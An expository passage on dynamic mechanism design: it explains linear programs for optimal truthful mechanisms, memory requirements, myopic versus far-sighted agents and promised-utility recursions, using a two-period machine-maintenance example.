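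Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the principle does not hold in general for sequential equilibrium. In their example, the first player will punish the second only if she believes that the second made a particular blunder and then saw a particular signal. The second player would not admit the blunder, because she would be punished for it. But suppose a mediator sometimes tells the second player beforehand that it will almost certainly ignore her later reports. When it does, she has no reason to hide the blunder, and the first player can form the belief that makes the punishment credible. The mediator cannot send this extra message in a system where players only report private information and the mediator only recommends actions.

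The failure requires more than one agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with a single agent, every Nash outcome is also the outcome of a truthful sequential equilibrium. This is because unexpected events can then follow only the agent's own deviations, and replacing a foolish response with a sensible one affects nobody else's incentives. They remark that papers on dynamic mechanisms often cite a 1986 article by Roger Myerson and then consider only truthful mechanisms, without quite claiming that this restriction is without loss of generality. Zhang and Conitzer cite the same article, but their model has only one agent, so the single-agent result covers it.

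### From frequencies to histories

The planner can now search among incentive compatible mechanisms using linear programming, which can handle constraints across states. Backward induction fails here because it chooses the best action for each state separately, while a change in the response to one report can make another report more tempting to the agent. A linear program maximizes a linear function of its variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and algorithms can solve it in time polynomial in its size.

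When the planner sees the state, the program has a simple form. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the process is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the planner takes action $a$. The planner solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{t,s,a}v^P_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_1(s,a)=P_0(s),\qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P_t(s,a,s')\,x_t(s,a).$$

The constraints require that the process start in each state with the given probability, and that the probability of being in $s'$ at the next step equal the total probability of moving into it. The planner recovers the policy by dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$.

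At the optimum, the machine in period 1 is good and is run with probability 1/2, and is worn and is serviced with probability 1/2. In period 2 it is good and is run with probability 1. The value is $3\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac12+3\cdot 1=5$, the same as under backward induction.

These frequencies keep the problem linear because each one already includes the probability of reaching the point where the action is taken. If the variables were the action probabilities instead, the value of period 2 would contain products of variables, such as the probability of a service in period 1 times the probability of a run in period 2.

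Zhang and Conitzer use the same idea but keep a separate account for every history. Their variable $x(h,s,a)$ is the probability that the record of reports and actions is $h$, the current report is $s$ and the planner takes action $a$, when the agent is truthful. Let $z(h,s)=\sum_a x(h,s,a)$ be the probability of reaching that record and report. The flow constraints become

$$z(\emptyset,s)=P_0(s),\qquad z\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)=P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')\,x(h,s,a).$$

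The sum on the right has disappeared because each record has only one predecessor. The mechanism's probabilities are $\pi(h,s,a)=x(h,s,a)/z(h,s)$, and the planner maximizes

$$\sum_{h,s,a}v^P_{|h|+1}(s,a)\,x(h,s,a).$$

With no further constraints, the answer for the machine would again be 5. The difference will come from the agent's incentives.

### Reports that cannot be true

The flow constraints as written do not determine an action after a report that has probability zero under truthful reporting, such as "worn" right after a service, although the mechanism must specify one. For that report, $z$ and every $x$ are zero, so $x/z$ is undefined.

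Suppose the planner runs a good machine and then services it, but services a worn machine and then runs it. Suppose it also fills the gap by servicing any machine reported as worn, which seems the natural response. An operator who reports "worn" twice then gets two services, and the planner's total is 3 whatever the machine's condition.

Zhang and Conitzer fill the gap with what they call phantom probability. They define an extended transition function

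$$P^E_t(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}P_t(s,a,s') & \text{if this is positive,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and use $P^E$ instead of $P$ in the flow constraints, including the one for the first state. Every report that can follow an action the planner might take now has a positive $z$, so the program determines a response to it. The probabilities at a given step may add up to more than 1. This does no harm, because the planner's objective counts only the histories that can really occur, and the agent's utility counts only the transitions that can. The choice of 1 is arbitrary. Any positive number would work, since the program divides by it wherever it would matter.

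An "impossible" report can be true, because the earlier report it contradicts may have been false. For example, a report of "worn" contradicts a record of "good" followed by a run, but an operator who called a worn machine good and now tells the truth will make this report. A report of "worn" right after a service, however, must be false.

Zhang and Sandholm handle impossible reports differently in their model, in which a mediator advises players who choose their own actions. A player who has no consistent message to send must stay silent, and the mediator then stops advising that player. Zhang and Conitzer's planner chooses the actions itself, so it must act even after an impossible report. It can treat the report as a possible one, for example by reading "worn" after a service as "good". A harsher response would not help the planner, because a lying agent can always avoid it by keeping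 its reports consistent.

### The constraint against a single lie

The program also needs the agent's utility in linear form. The onward utility $u_A^M(h,s)$ contains products of action probabilities from different steps, so Zhang and Conitzer multiply it by the probability of getting there. Write $\bar u(h,s)$ for this scaled onward utility under truthful reporting. It satisfies

$$\bar u(h,s)=\sum_a\Big[v^A_{|h|+1}(s,a)\,x(h,s,a)+\sum_{s':\,P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')>0}\bar u\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)\Big],$$

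which is linear in the variables. Working backward from the last step shows that $\bar u(h,s)=z(h,s)\,u_A^M(h,s)$.

Now suppose the true state is $s$, and the agent reports $\hat s$ once and tells the truth from then on. Its scaled utility is

$$\bar u(h,s,\hat s)=\sum_a v^A_{|h|+1}(s,a)\,x(h,\hat s,a)+\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')}{P^E_{|h|+1}(\hat s,a,s')}\;\bar u\big(h+(\hat s,a),s'\big).$$

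The planner responds to $\hat s$, so the action frequencies are those for $\hat s$, but the agent's value and the next state depend on the true state $s$. The later utilities are weighted by the transition probabilities from $\hat s$, because the flow constraints are written as if the report were true. The fraction replaces these probabilities with those from $s$. Phantom probability also helps here by keeping the denominator from being zero.

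To compare truth with the lie, the planner must put both on the same scale. Truth has the factor $z(h,s)$ and the lie has the factor $z(h,\hat s)$. Let $s_p$ and $a_p$ be the last reported state and action in $h$. The constraint is

$$\bar u(h,s)\;\ge\;\frac{P^E_{|h|}(s_p,a_p,s)}{P^E_{|h|}(s_p,a_p,\hat s)}\;\bar u(h,s,\hat s)\qquad\text{for all } h,\ s,\ \hat s.$$

For the empty history, the fraction is the ratio of the two initial probabilities. All these fractions are fixed numbers that the planner computes from the problem's description, so the constraints are linear.

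Suppose the planner again uses the rule "run, then service" after a first report of "good", and "service, then run" after "worn", but now ignores the second report. Each first report has probability 1/2. A truthful operator of a worn machine gets a service in period 1, so $\bar u(\emptyset,\text{worn})=\tfrac12$. If the operator reports "good" instead, it gets nothing in period 1. In period 2 the machine is still worn, and the operator's honest report contradicts the record. The phantom probability of that report is 1 and the planner services the machine, so $\bar u(\emptyset,\text{worn},\text{good})=\tfrac12$ and the constraint holds with equality.

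### Why single lies are enough

An agent with a long horizon can coordinate many lies. Even in the two-period machine example, the operator has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ reporting strategies, because he chooses between two reports for each of the ten combinations of five records and two true states. The program needs only ten constraints against false reports, one for each combination, because an agent who cannot gain from a single lie after any record cannot gain from any combination of lies.

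Let $W(h,s)$ be the most the agent can get from now on when the planner's record is $h$ and the true state is $s$. The record may already contain lies. The claim is that $W(h,s)=u_A^M(h,s)$, so that telling the truth from now on is optimal.

At the last step the agent has one report left to make. It can lie only once, and by assumption that doesn't pay. Now suppose the claim holds at the next step, and the agent considers reporting $\hat s$ now. The most it can get is

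$$\sum_a\pi(h,\hat s,a)\Big[v^A_{|h|+1}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')\,W\big(h+(\hat s,a),s'\big)\Big].$$

By the induction hypothesis, $W$ on the right equals the utility of telling the truth from the next step on, so the expression is the value of lying once and then being truthful. By assumption, this value is at most $u_A^M(h,s)$. The claim therefore holds at this step and, by induction, at the first step, where it means that the mechanism is incentive compatible.

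The proof needs the single-lie constraint to hold after every record, including records that only a past lie could have produced. It also assumes that the agent's future depends on the record and the current true state, but not on earlier true states. This is true by definition in a Markov decision process. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study a broad class of economic mechanisms with payments. They concentrate on Markov environments because there they can require agents to be truthful even after lying, which lets them check one lie at a time.

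Their *Supplement to "Dynamic Mechanism Design"* (2014) includes a counterexample for other environments. A buyer learns one number in each of two periods, and an item is worth the product of the two. Each number is high or low, say 0.8 or 0.5. The seller sells the item for 0.5 only if the buyer reports two high numbers.

A buyer with two high numbers values the item at 0.64 and wants to buy. A buyer who reported a low first number as high, and whose second number is high, values the item at only 0.4 and should report a low second number to avoid the purchase. The two buyers have the same record and the same current number but want different outcomes, so no rule that depends only on those two things can keep both honest and still make the intended sale. The seller's offer is still good, since no buyer gains by lying in the first place, but requiring honesty after every record would wrongly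 exclude it. One remedy, which Pavan and colleagues attribute to Townsend, is to have the agent report its whole history in every period. The full history then serves as the state, and the Markov property holds again.

### The best mechanism for the machine

The machine example is small enough to solve by hand. An operator with a good machine can get as many services as one with a worn machine by making the same reports. The operator cares only about services, so if honesty is optimal for both, both must expect the same number of services, $k$.

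The planner then looks for the best way to provide $k$ services in each condition.

| Services $k$ | Planner's best total, machine starts good | Planner's best total, machine starts worn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (run, run) | 0 (run, run) | 3 |
| 1 | 5 (run, service) | 4 (service, run) | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 (service, service) | 3 (service, service) | 3 |

The planner can also provide a fractional number of services by randomizing. The best totals then lie on straight lines between the rows, so the average rises from 3 at $k=0$ to its maximum of 4.5 at $k=1$, then falls back to 3 at $k=2$.

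The best mechanism therefore runs and then services a machine reported as good, and services and then runs one reported as worn. The planner ignores the second report. The planner gets 4.5, compared with 4 for the best blind plan, 4.48 for the unreliable gauge and 5 for full observation. The operator gets 1.

The planner loses nothing when the machine starts worn, because it then acts as it would under full observation. Its only loss comes from servicing a machine that starts good and doesn't need it. It does this in period 2, where the loss is $3-2=1$, rather than in period 1, where the loss would be $3-1=2$. The machine is good in period 2 after either first report, but the planner services it only if that report was "good", so its second action depends on the first report as well as the current state.

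The figure of 4.5 depends on how the operator behaves when it is indifferent. Every report earns it exactly one service, so it does equally well by lying or telling the truth. An operator that always reports "worn", perhaps to save itself an inspection, reduces the planner's expected total to 4. One that always reports the opposite of the truth reduces it to 3.

*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that a planner can rely on the principle in every environment only if it assumes that agents will play the equilibrium the planner prefers. The proof uses two agents who may coordinate on the truth or on a lie. In the machine example, which has a single operator, this optimistic assumption adds 0.5 to the planner's value. Under any mechanism, the operator has some reporting strategy that ignores the machine's condition and is optimal for the operator in both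 conditions. If the operator uses that strategy, its reports are as useless as an opposed operator's, so a planner who expects the operator to break ties in the worst way can get no more than 4, the value of the blind plan.

### Mechanisms without randomness

The best mechanism for the machine is deterministic. When the planner sees the state, a deterministic policy is always among the best, but incentive constraints can make randomness valuable. Suppose a service in period 2 is worth 2 to the operator instead of 1. Under the best mechanism, if the operator reports "worn", the planner still services the machine in period 1 and runs it in period 2, which gives the operator 1. If the operator reports "good", the planner runs the machine in period 1 and then, with probability 1/2, services it in period 2, which also gives the operator 1 on average. The planner gets 5.5 from a good machine and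 4 from a worn one, for an expected total of 4.75.

Without randomness, the planner has to match the operator's utilities exactly. "Run, then service" gives the operator 2 and "service, then run" gives it 1, so the planner can no longer use one for good machines and the other for worn ones. The best deterministic mechanism is "service, then run" in both conditions, which yields 4, the same as ignoring the reports.

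Some planners may still want a deterministic rule, perhaps because people find a lottery over maintenance hard to accept or audit. The best deterministic rule is harder to compute. Zhang and Conitzer cite earlier work by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showing that the problem is NP-hard even with one agent and one period.

In practice, the planner can add a variable $c(h,s,a)$ that must be 0 or 1 for each action, with the constraints

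$$x(h,s,a)\le c(h,s,a),\qquad \sum_a c(h,s,a)=1.$$

Only one action can then have positive probability after each record and report. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. However, commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi often exploit the structure of real problems.

The same contrast appears in a narrower problem that Christos Papadimitriou and three co-authors studied in 2016. A seller offers one item per period, and a buyer's values for different items may be correlated. According to Zhang and Conitzer, finding the best deterministic mechanism is computationally hard even with one buyer and two items. If the seller may randomize, a linear program of polynomial size solves the problem for a fixed number of periods and a fixed number of independent buyers. With one buyer, this is a special case of Zhang and Conitzer's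 program in which the seller cares only about revenue and a sale does not change what later items are worth to the buyer.

### How large the program becomes

Zhang and Conitzer's main theorem is that their program finds an optimal mechanism in time polynomial in $|S|^T$, $|A|^T$ and the number of bits needed to write each input number. For a fixed horizon $T$, this is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The theorem also covers payments and participation constraints, which add linear terms to the program. It still holds if the agent discounts the future, in which case the discount factor multiplies the agent's later utilities.

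The planner is looking for the best strategy to commit to in a game with many moves. Zhang and Conitzer note that finding such a strategy is NP-hard for two-player games in general, so an efficient algorithm was not guaranteed. Their problem is easier because the agent only makes reports, and the revelation principle lets the planner consider only mechanisms under which the agent reports truthfully.

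The horizon is in the exponent, however. There are $(|S|\,|A|)^t$ records of length $t$, and each needs a variable for every current report and action. The number of action variables is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(|S|\,|A|)^t.$$

With two states and two actions, this gives $4+16=20$ variables for the two-period machine. Five periods need 1,364, ten need about 1.4 million, and twenty need about 1.5 trillion. An ordinary process of the same size needs only 80 frequencies for twenty periods.

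A general-purpose solver is not the only way to find the optimum. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, turn the search into a contest between two learning algorithms. One chooses a mechanism and the other looks for the most profitable lie. With a single agent, the first algorithm tries to maximize

$$u_P^M(\emptyset)-\lambda\,\max_r\big[u_A^{M,r}(\emptyset)-u_A^M(\emptyset)\big],$$

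where $\lambda$ is a penalty on the agent's gain from lying. Once $\lambda$ exceeds a critical value, the solutions are the same as those of the original problem.

For the machine, the critical value of $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose the planner runs the machine twice after a first report of "good", and services it and then runs it after a first report of "worn". This plan would be worth 5 if the operator were honest, but the operator can gain 1/2 on average by always reporting "worn". The penalized value is therefore $5-\lambda/2$, which is below 4.5 when $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

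On 23 benchmark games, Zhang and colleagues found that their method was typically more than ten times as fast as existing methods based on linear programming. In those tests the algorithms still worked on an explicit game tree, which grows with the horizon just as the linear program does. For a sequential auction, Zhang and colleagues instead used deep reinforcement learning, which represents the strategies with neural networks and so avoids listing every history.

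## What the plan has to remember

A planner who sees the state needs no memory, because the current state contains everything about the past that still matters. If the planner relies on reports instead, it may need to remember earlier periods as well. For example, under the best mechanism for the machine, the machine is good in period 2 after either first report, but the planner services it only if the planner ran it in period 1.

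An operator who reported "good" in period 1 went without a service then, and was willing to do so because one was due in period 2. An operator who reported "worn" has already had its service. The machine's condition in period 2 does not show which report the operator made, so the planner has to remember it.

The planner with the gauge needed to remember the past only as evidence about the machine's present condition. With a far-sighted agent, the planner must also remember what it has promised the agent. The myopic case is much simpler because the agent doesn't value future rewards, so the planner has no promises to track.

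### What a memoryless planner loses

A memoryless planner can get at most 4 from the machine. In period 2 the operator makes whichever report is more likely to bring a service, and its period 1 report doesn't affect its chances of getting one then. So in period 1 it also makes whichever report is more likely to bring an immediate service. It will report both conditions honestly only if both reports are equally likely to bring a service. The same is true in period 2 if the machine could be in either condition. The planner therefore gains nothing by basing its actions on the reports, and its best choice is the blind plan "service, then run".

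The planner can reach 4.5 with a single bit of memory. It remembers whether it serviced the machine in period 1, then does the opposite in period 2.

In other problems the loss is far greater. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the best memoryless mechanism can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best mechanism's value, whether the agent is far-sighted or myopic.

In an example with a far-sighted agent, there are $n$ states and $n$ actions, both numbered from 1 to $n$. The initial state is equally likely to be any of the $n$ states, and it stays the same for two periods. In period 1, the planner gets 1 if the action's number matches the state's and 0 otherwise, while the agent gets 1 if the numbers don't match. In period 2, the planner gets 0 for every action, and the agent gets 1 if the numbers match.

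A planner with memory can choose the action that matches the first report and play it in both periods. An honest agent then gets 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, while an agent who lies gets 1 and then 0, because the planner repeats the wrong action when the agent would like the right one. The agent gains nothing by lying, and the planner gets 1, the most it can get.

Without memory, the planner cannot make period 2 depend on the first report, so the agent's only concern in period 1 is to avoid the matching action. Let $\pi_1(j,i)$ be the probability of action $i$ after a first report of $j$. Honesty then requires $\pi_1(i,i)\le\pi_1(j,i)$ for all $i$ and $j$. Averaging over $j$ gives a bound on the planner's value:

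$$\frac1n\sum_i\pi_1(i,i)\;\le\;\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\pi_1(j,i)\;=\;\frac1n.$$

The last step holds because the action probabilities after each report add up to 1. With a hundred states, a memoryless planner gets at most 1 percent of what a planner with memory gets.

This example corrects the one that Zhang and Conitzer print. In theirs, every state turns into the same state in period 2, so a later favor is worth as much to a liar as to an honest agent. A liar can then get 2 and an honest agent at most 1, and no mechanism, with or without memory, gives the planner more than $1/n$. The theorem still holds because, in the corrected example, the state persists and the agent wants the matching action in period 2. If that match were worth 2 to the agent instead of 1, the agent would strictly prefer honesty to lying.

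Their example for a myopic agent works as printed. The state again persists, but neither party gets any reward in period 1. In period 2, the planner gets 1 if the action matches the state, and the agent gets 1 if it does not. The planner can get 1 by asking for the state in period 1, when the agent has no reason to lie, and using the answer in period 2. A planner that has forgotten the answer must ask again in period 2, when the agent has a reason to lie, and the bound of $1/n$ applies.

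Finding the best memoryless mechanism is also hard. Zhang and Conitzer prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best such mechanism's value. When the agent is far-sighted, their proof gives it the valuation opposite to the planner's, so the planner can do no better than a blind plan.

The example for a myopic agent is a problem with two actions, one of which gives the agent a tiny benefit in every state and at every step. If some report made that action more likely, the agent would always make that report, so the planner has to respond to all reports the same way. Without memory, this again leaves only a blind plan. A planner that remembers the last report does better because it can use the report one step later, when the agent can no longer change it.

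The linear program for optimal mechanisms does not help here because, in a memoryless mechanism, the ratio $x(h,s,a)/z(h,s)$ must be the same for all records $h$ of the same length, and that condition is not linear in the variables.

### A myopic agent: one step of memory is enough

Against a myopic agent, the planner needs to remember only the last reported state and the last action. Zhang and Conitzer show that the best mechanism using only these two, the time and the current report is as good as any mechanism that uses the whole record.

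Because a myopic agent considers only the current step $t=|h|+1$, a mechanism is incentive compatible for it if

$$\sum_a\pi(h,s,a)\,v^A_t(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(h,\hat s,a)\,v^A_t(s,a)\qquad\text{for all }h,\ s,\ \hat s.$$

Each of these constraints involves a single record $h$. If the planner replaces its rule after one record with its rule after another record of the same length, the agent remains honest at that step and at every earlier one.

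The proof uses this freedom to swap rules. Let $M$ be any incentive compatible mechanism, and suppose the record $h$ ends with the state $s_p$ and the action $a_p$. Before it hears the next report, the planner expects

$$G^M(h)=\sum_s P_{t-1}(s_p,a_p,s)\,u^M_P(h,s).$$

The probabilities depend only on $s_p$ and $a_p$, because the earlier reports were true and the process is Markov. Among all records of this length that end in the same pair, let $h^*$ be the one with the highest $G^M$. The new mechanism $M'$ responds after every such record as $M$ does after $h^*$. It therefore uses only the time, the last pair and the current report.

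Backward induction shows that the planner loses nothing by using $M'$ instead of $M$. At the last step, $G^{M'}(h)=G^M(h^*)\ge G^M(h)$. At an earlier step, suppose that $G^{M'}\ge G^M$ holds for every record at the next step. After $h$, the planner acts as $M$ would after $h^*$, and by assumption what follows is worth at least as much as under $M$. So $G^{M'}(h)\ge G^M(h^*)\ge G^M(h)$. At the empty record, this means that $M'$ is worth at least as much as $M$.

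The argument fails for a far-sighted agent. Such an agent chooses its reports partly for what happens afterward, so replacing the continuation after a given record can make an earlier lie profitable.

The planner needs the previous state even though the agent truthfully reports the current one. The agent is truthful only if the planner's response to each report gives it no reason to lie, which limits how far the planner can act on the report. The previous state and action are also evidence about the current state, and the agent can no longer influence them.

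### Solving one small problem at a time

This result leads to a fast algorithm. Like ordinary planning, the algorithm works backward from the last step, but it solves a small mechanism design problem where ordinary planning takes a maximum. At each step $t$, it does the following.

1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it computes $u_t(s,a)$, the planner's value from taking $a$ in $s$ now and following the mechanism already computed for later steps.
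2. For each possible last pair $(s_p,a_p)$, it finds the best one-period mechanism, treating $P_{t-1}(s_p,a_p,s)$ as the probability of each state and $u_t(s,a)$ as the planner's value.

The one-period problem is a linear program:

$$\max_{\pi\ge0}\ \sum_s P_{t-1}(s_p,a_p,s)\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,u_t(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_a\pi(s,a)\,v^A_t(s,a)\ge\sum_a\pi(\hat s,a)\,v^A_t(s,a).$$

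Each program has $|S|\cdot|A|$ variables, and the algorithm solves at most $T\cdot|S|\cdot|A|$ of them, so the running time is linear in the horizon. With two states, two actions and twenty periods, the algorithm solves 77 programs with four variables each. The general program for a far-sighted agent would have about 1.5 trillion variables.

If the planner wants a deterministic mechanism, it can require each one-period mechanism to be deterministic. The resulting problem is again hard in the worst case, but Zhang and Conitzer think it is reasonable to expect commercial solvers to handle it in practice.

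If the machine's operator is myopic, it makes whichever report is more likely to bring a service in the current period, whatever the machine's condition. The one-period constraints therefore force the planner to respond to both reports in the same way. In period 2, the planner bases its action on the last report and action.

| Report and action in period 1 | Condition in period 2 | Planner's action in period 2 | Planner's value in period 2 |
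|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | good | run | 3 |
| Good, service | good | run | 3 |
| Worn, run | worn | service | 2 |
| Worn, service | good | run | 3 |

In period 1 the planner must also treat both reports alike. If it runs the machine, it expects $\tfrac12(3+3)+\tfrac12(0+2)=4$. If it services the machine, it expects $1+3=4$. The best mechanism is therefore worth 4, compared with 4.5 for a far-sighted operator. A far-sighted operator of a good machine will wait until period 2 for a service, when an unnecessary service reduces the planner's reward by only 1 instead of 2. A myopic operator gives no weight to a service in period 2, so promising one does not persuade it to wait.

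Between these extremes, suppose the operator gives period 2 a weight of $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The planner can service a worn machine at once, which gives the operator 1. If the report is "good", the planner can promise a service in period 2 and reduce the probability of a service in period 1 from 1 to $1-\delta$. The operator still expects $(1-\delta)+\delta=1$, so it has no reason to lie. The promised service lowers the planner's payoff by 1, and the less likely service in period 1 raises it by $2\delta$, so the planner gains only if $\delta$ exceeds 1/2. The best mechanism is worth 4 up to that point and $3.5+\delta$ beyond it.

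A myopic operator can be better for the planner than a far-sighted one. Suppose the machine starts good with probability 3/4. The planner can run it in period 1 whatever the report and service it in period 2 if the operator reported "worn". A myopic operator has no reason to lie in period 1, and the planner expects $\tfrac34\cdot6+\tfrac14\cdot2=5$. A far-sighted operator would always report "worn" under this rule. The best mechanism for a far-sighted operator provides one service in either condition and gives the planner an expected $\tfrac34\cdot5+\tfrac14\cdot4=4.75$. The myopic operator reveals the machine's condition without needing an incentive, although the planner can use the information only one period later. In Zhang and Conitzer's simulations, too, which kind of agent is better for the planner depends on how much the agent's interests conflict with the planner's.

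### Promised utility

When the agent is far-sighted, the planner usually needs far less information than the whole record contains. An earlier report affects the agent's incentives only through what the agent expects to receive afterward. The planner can therefore try to replace the record with the promised utility, which is the utility it has committed to give the agent from that point on. It then looks for the continuation that is best for itself among those that deliver that utility.

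Edward Green, Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava introduced the idea of using promises to the agent as a state variable in two papers in 1987, and Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall developed it in 1990. *Computing Dynamic Optimal Mechanisms When Hidden Types Are Markov* (Fukushima and Waki, 2011) describes it as a breakthrough because it let economists compute long contracts by tracking one variable instead of a whole history. The approach has since become standard for incentive problems. *Recursive methods for incentive problems* (Messner, Pavoni and Sleet, 2012) also derives dual versions of the recursions that use promises.

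A promise works like a bank balance. Zhang and Conitzer point to research on sharing resources such as computing time without money, in which a user gets something now by giving up something it would have received later. Some of these schemes track the balance in an artificial currency.

The idea is simplest when each state is drawn independently, with probabilities $p_t(s)$ that neither earlier states nor earlier actions affect. Let $J_t(w)$ be the most the planner can expect from step $t$ onward if it has promised the agent $w$. For each report $s$ and action $a$, the planner chooses a probability $\pi(s,a)$ and a new promise $w'(s,a)$:

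$$J_t(w)=\max_{\pi,\,w'}\ \sum_s p_t(s)\sum_a\pi(s,a)\big[v^P_t(s,a)+J_{t+1}(w'(s,a))\big].$$

It must satisfy two conditions. The first is promise-keeping, which requires that the agent receive $w$ on average, partly now and partly as new promises:

$$\sum_s p_t(s)\sum_a\pi(s,a)\big[v^A_t(s,a)+w'(s,a)\big]=w.$$

The other is truth-telling:

$$\sum_a\pi(s,a)\big[v^A_t(s,a)+w'(s,a)\big]\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi(\hat s,a)\big[v^A_t(s,a)+w'(\hat s,a)\big]\qquad\text{for all }s,\ \hat s.$$

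The plan does not need to record how a promise to the agent came about, because two histories that leave the same amount promised lead to the same planning problem from then on.

Fukushima and Waki caution that a single number is useful only if the problem built on it is well behaved. One can always encode a long history in the digits of one number, but a small change in that number could represent a completely different history. The value function would change abruptly between nearby numbers, so a computer could not approximate it from a grid of points.

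### Why one promise is not enough

Under the truth-telling condition above, an agent who reports $\hat s$ gets the same new promise $w'(\hat s,a)$ whether the report is true or false. This is correct when the next state is independent of the current one, because an honest agent and a liar then have the same prospects, but it is wrong when the state persists. An operator who reports that a worn machine is good still has a worn machine, and may value the rest of the plan differently from an operator whose machine is good.

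The example with $n$ states shows how this can go wrong. The planner plays the action matching the first report $i$ and owes an honest agent a value of 1 in period 2. If we add a period-2 action that gives the agent 1 in every state and the planner 0.1, a planner that remembers only that it owes 1 will choose the new action. This keeps the promise and earns the planner 0.1, but an agent who lied in period 1 also gets 1. The agent therefore lies, because lying now gives it 2 in total and honesty gives it only 1.

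To prevent this, the planner has to remember that an honest agent should get 1 and a liar should get 0. Only repeating action $i$ gives both payoffs, so the best mechanism gives up the 0.1. Once the agent has honestly reported $i$, the new action would benefit the planner without hurting the agent, but the planner has committed not to use it. In an early note, *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*, Christopher Phelan finds that optimal mechanisms are generally inefficient after the fact in this way when private information is linked over time.

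In *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*, Phelan and Fernandes (1999) trace the difficulty to private information that carries over from one period to the next. It makes the agent's ranking of the possible continuations depend on what only the agent knows, whereas both parties would otherwise know that ranking. To solve this, they add a threat-keeping constraint to the promise-keeping and truth-telling constraints.

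In the notation used here, let $w(s)$ be the onward utility that a continuation gives to an agent who is now in state $s$. Suppose the last report was $s_p$ and the planner took action $a_p$. The true state at that time may have been some other state $q$. The continuation must satisfy

$$\sum_s P_{t-1}(q,a_p,s)\,w(s)=U(q)\qquad\text{for every state }q.$$

For $q=s_p$, this is promise-keeping, and $U(s_p)$ is what the planner promised an honest agent. For every other $q$, it is threat-keeping, and $U(q)$ is what the planner said an agent would get if it had been in $q$ and lied. In the example above, the promise is 1 and every threat is 0.

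While the agent is truthful, the planner never carries out its threats against lying. But the threats still limit what it can do for an honest agent, because the same continuation determines both how a liar would be punished and how an honest agent is treated.

### A vector of promises

Doepke and Townsend (2006), in *Dynamic mechanism design with hidden income and hidden actions*, record the same information in a different form. Their planner makes one promise $w(s)$ for each state the agent may be in now, instead of one for each state it may have been in before. The planner then asks the agent for its current state and keeps the promise for the state it reports. An earlier lie does not matter, because the current state determines everything about the agent's future except what the planner will do.

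The planner has to remember the utility it promised the agent in each state. It can forget the rest of the record and choose the best continuation afresh at any point, as long as it honors every one of these promises. If it honored only their average, it might shift utility from one state to another, which would change the agent's incentive to report honestly in the previous period.

Adapted to a planner who takes all the actions itself, their recursion is as follows. Let $V_t(w,s)$ be the planner's best onward utility when it owes the vector $w$ and the agent truthfully reports $s$. The planner chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and a new vector $w'_a$ to go with it:

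$$V_t(w,s)=\max_{\pi,\,w'}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\Big[v^P_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(w'_a,s')\Big]$$

subject to

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[v^A_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,w'_a(s')\Big]=w(s),$$

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[v^A_t(\hat s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(\hat s,a,s')\,w'_a(s')\Big]\le w(\hat s)\qquad\text{for every }\hat s\ne s.$$

The equality is the promise-keeping constraint. The inequalities ensure that an agent whose true state is $\hat s$ cannot get more by reporting $s$ than the planner has promised it for telling the truth. They use that agent's values and transition probabilities, which a single promise does not include.

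After the last step, all values and promises are zero. The planner works backward from there, then chooses the starting vector $w$ that maximizes $\sum_s P_0(s)V_1(w,s)$. It may use only promises that some continuation can deliver, so it must also compute the set of deliverable vectors at each step.

The vector fixes the agent's payoff from reporting honestly in every state, so the planner can solve a separate problem for each report, as ordinary backward induction does for each state. The promised payoffs keep the planner's responses to different reports consistent with one another.

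### The machine's second period

In period 2, let $w$ be the probability that the planner services the machine. The operator gets 1 from a service in either condition, so the promises for "good" and "worn" must be equal. If they differed, the operator would make the report with the higher promise. The deliverable vectors are therefore $(w,w)$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, and the planner's value for each condition is

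$$V_2(w,\text{good})=3(1-w)+2w=3-w,\qquad V_2(w,\text{worn})=0\cdot(1-w)+2w=2w.$$

Each unit of promised utility costs the planner 1 if the machine is good and benefits it by 2 if the machine is worn.

In period 1 the promises for the two conditions must again be equal, and their common amount is $k$, the number of services the operator expects. If $k$ is at most 1, the planner runs a good machine now for 3 and promises $k$ services for period 2, which is worth $3-k$ to the planner. It services a worn machine now with probability $k$, for a total of 4, and otherwise runs it in both periods for 0. This gives

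$$V_1(k,\text{good})=6-k,\qquad V_1(k,\text{worn})=4k\qquad(0\le k\le1).$$

The average is $3+\tfrac32k$, which rises to 4.5 at $k=1$. As in the earlier calculation, promising more than one service lowers it again.

The optimum is therefore $k=1$. The planner enters period 2 with a promise of 1 if the agent reported "good" and 0 if it reported "worn". This number replaces the record, and the planner then services a good machine if the promise is 1 and runs it if the promise is 0.

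The planner needs only one promise because this operator values a service equally whether the machine is good or worn. Otherwise it might have needed two, since the machine's state persists when the planner runs it. Suppose a service in period 2 were worth 1 to the operator of a good machine and 2 to the operator of a worn one. If the planner promised that service after a report of "good", an honest operator would get 1 from it, while an operator who had misreported a worn machine would get 2. The planner would have to keep track of both amounts.

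### Keeping the linear programs small

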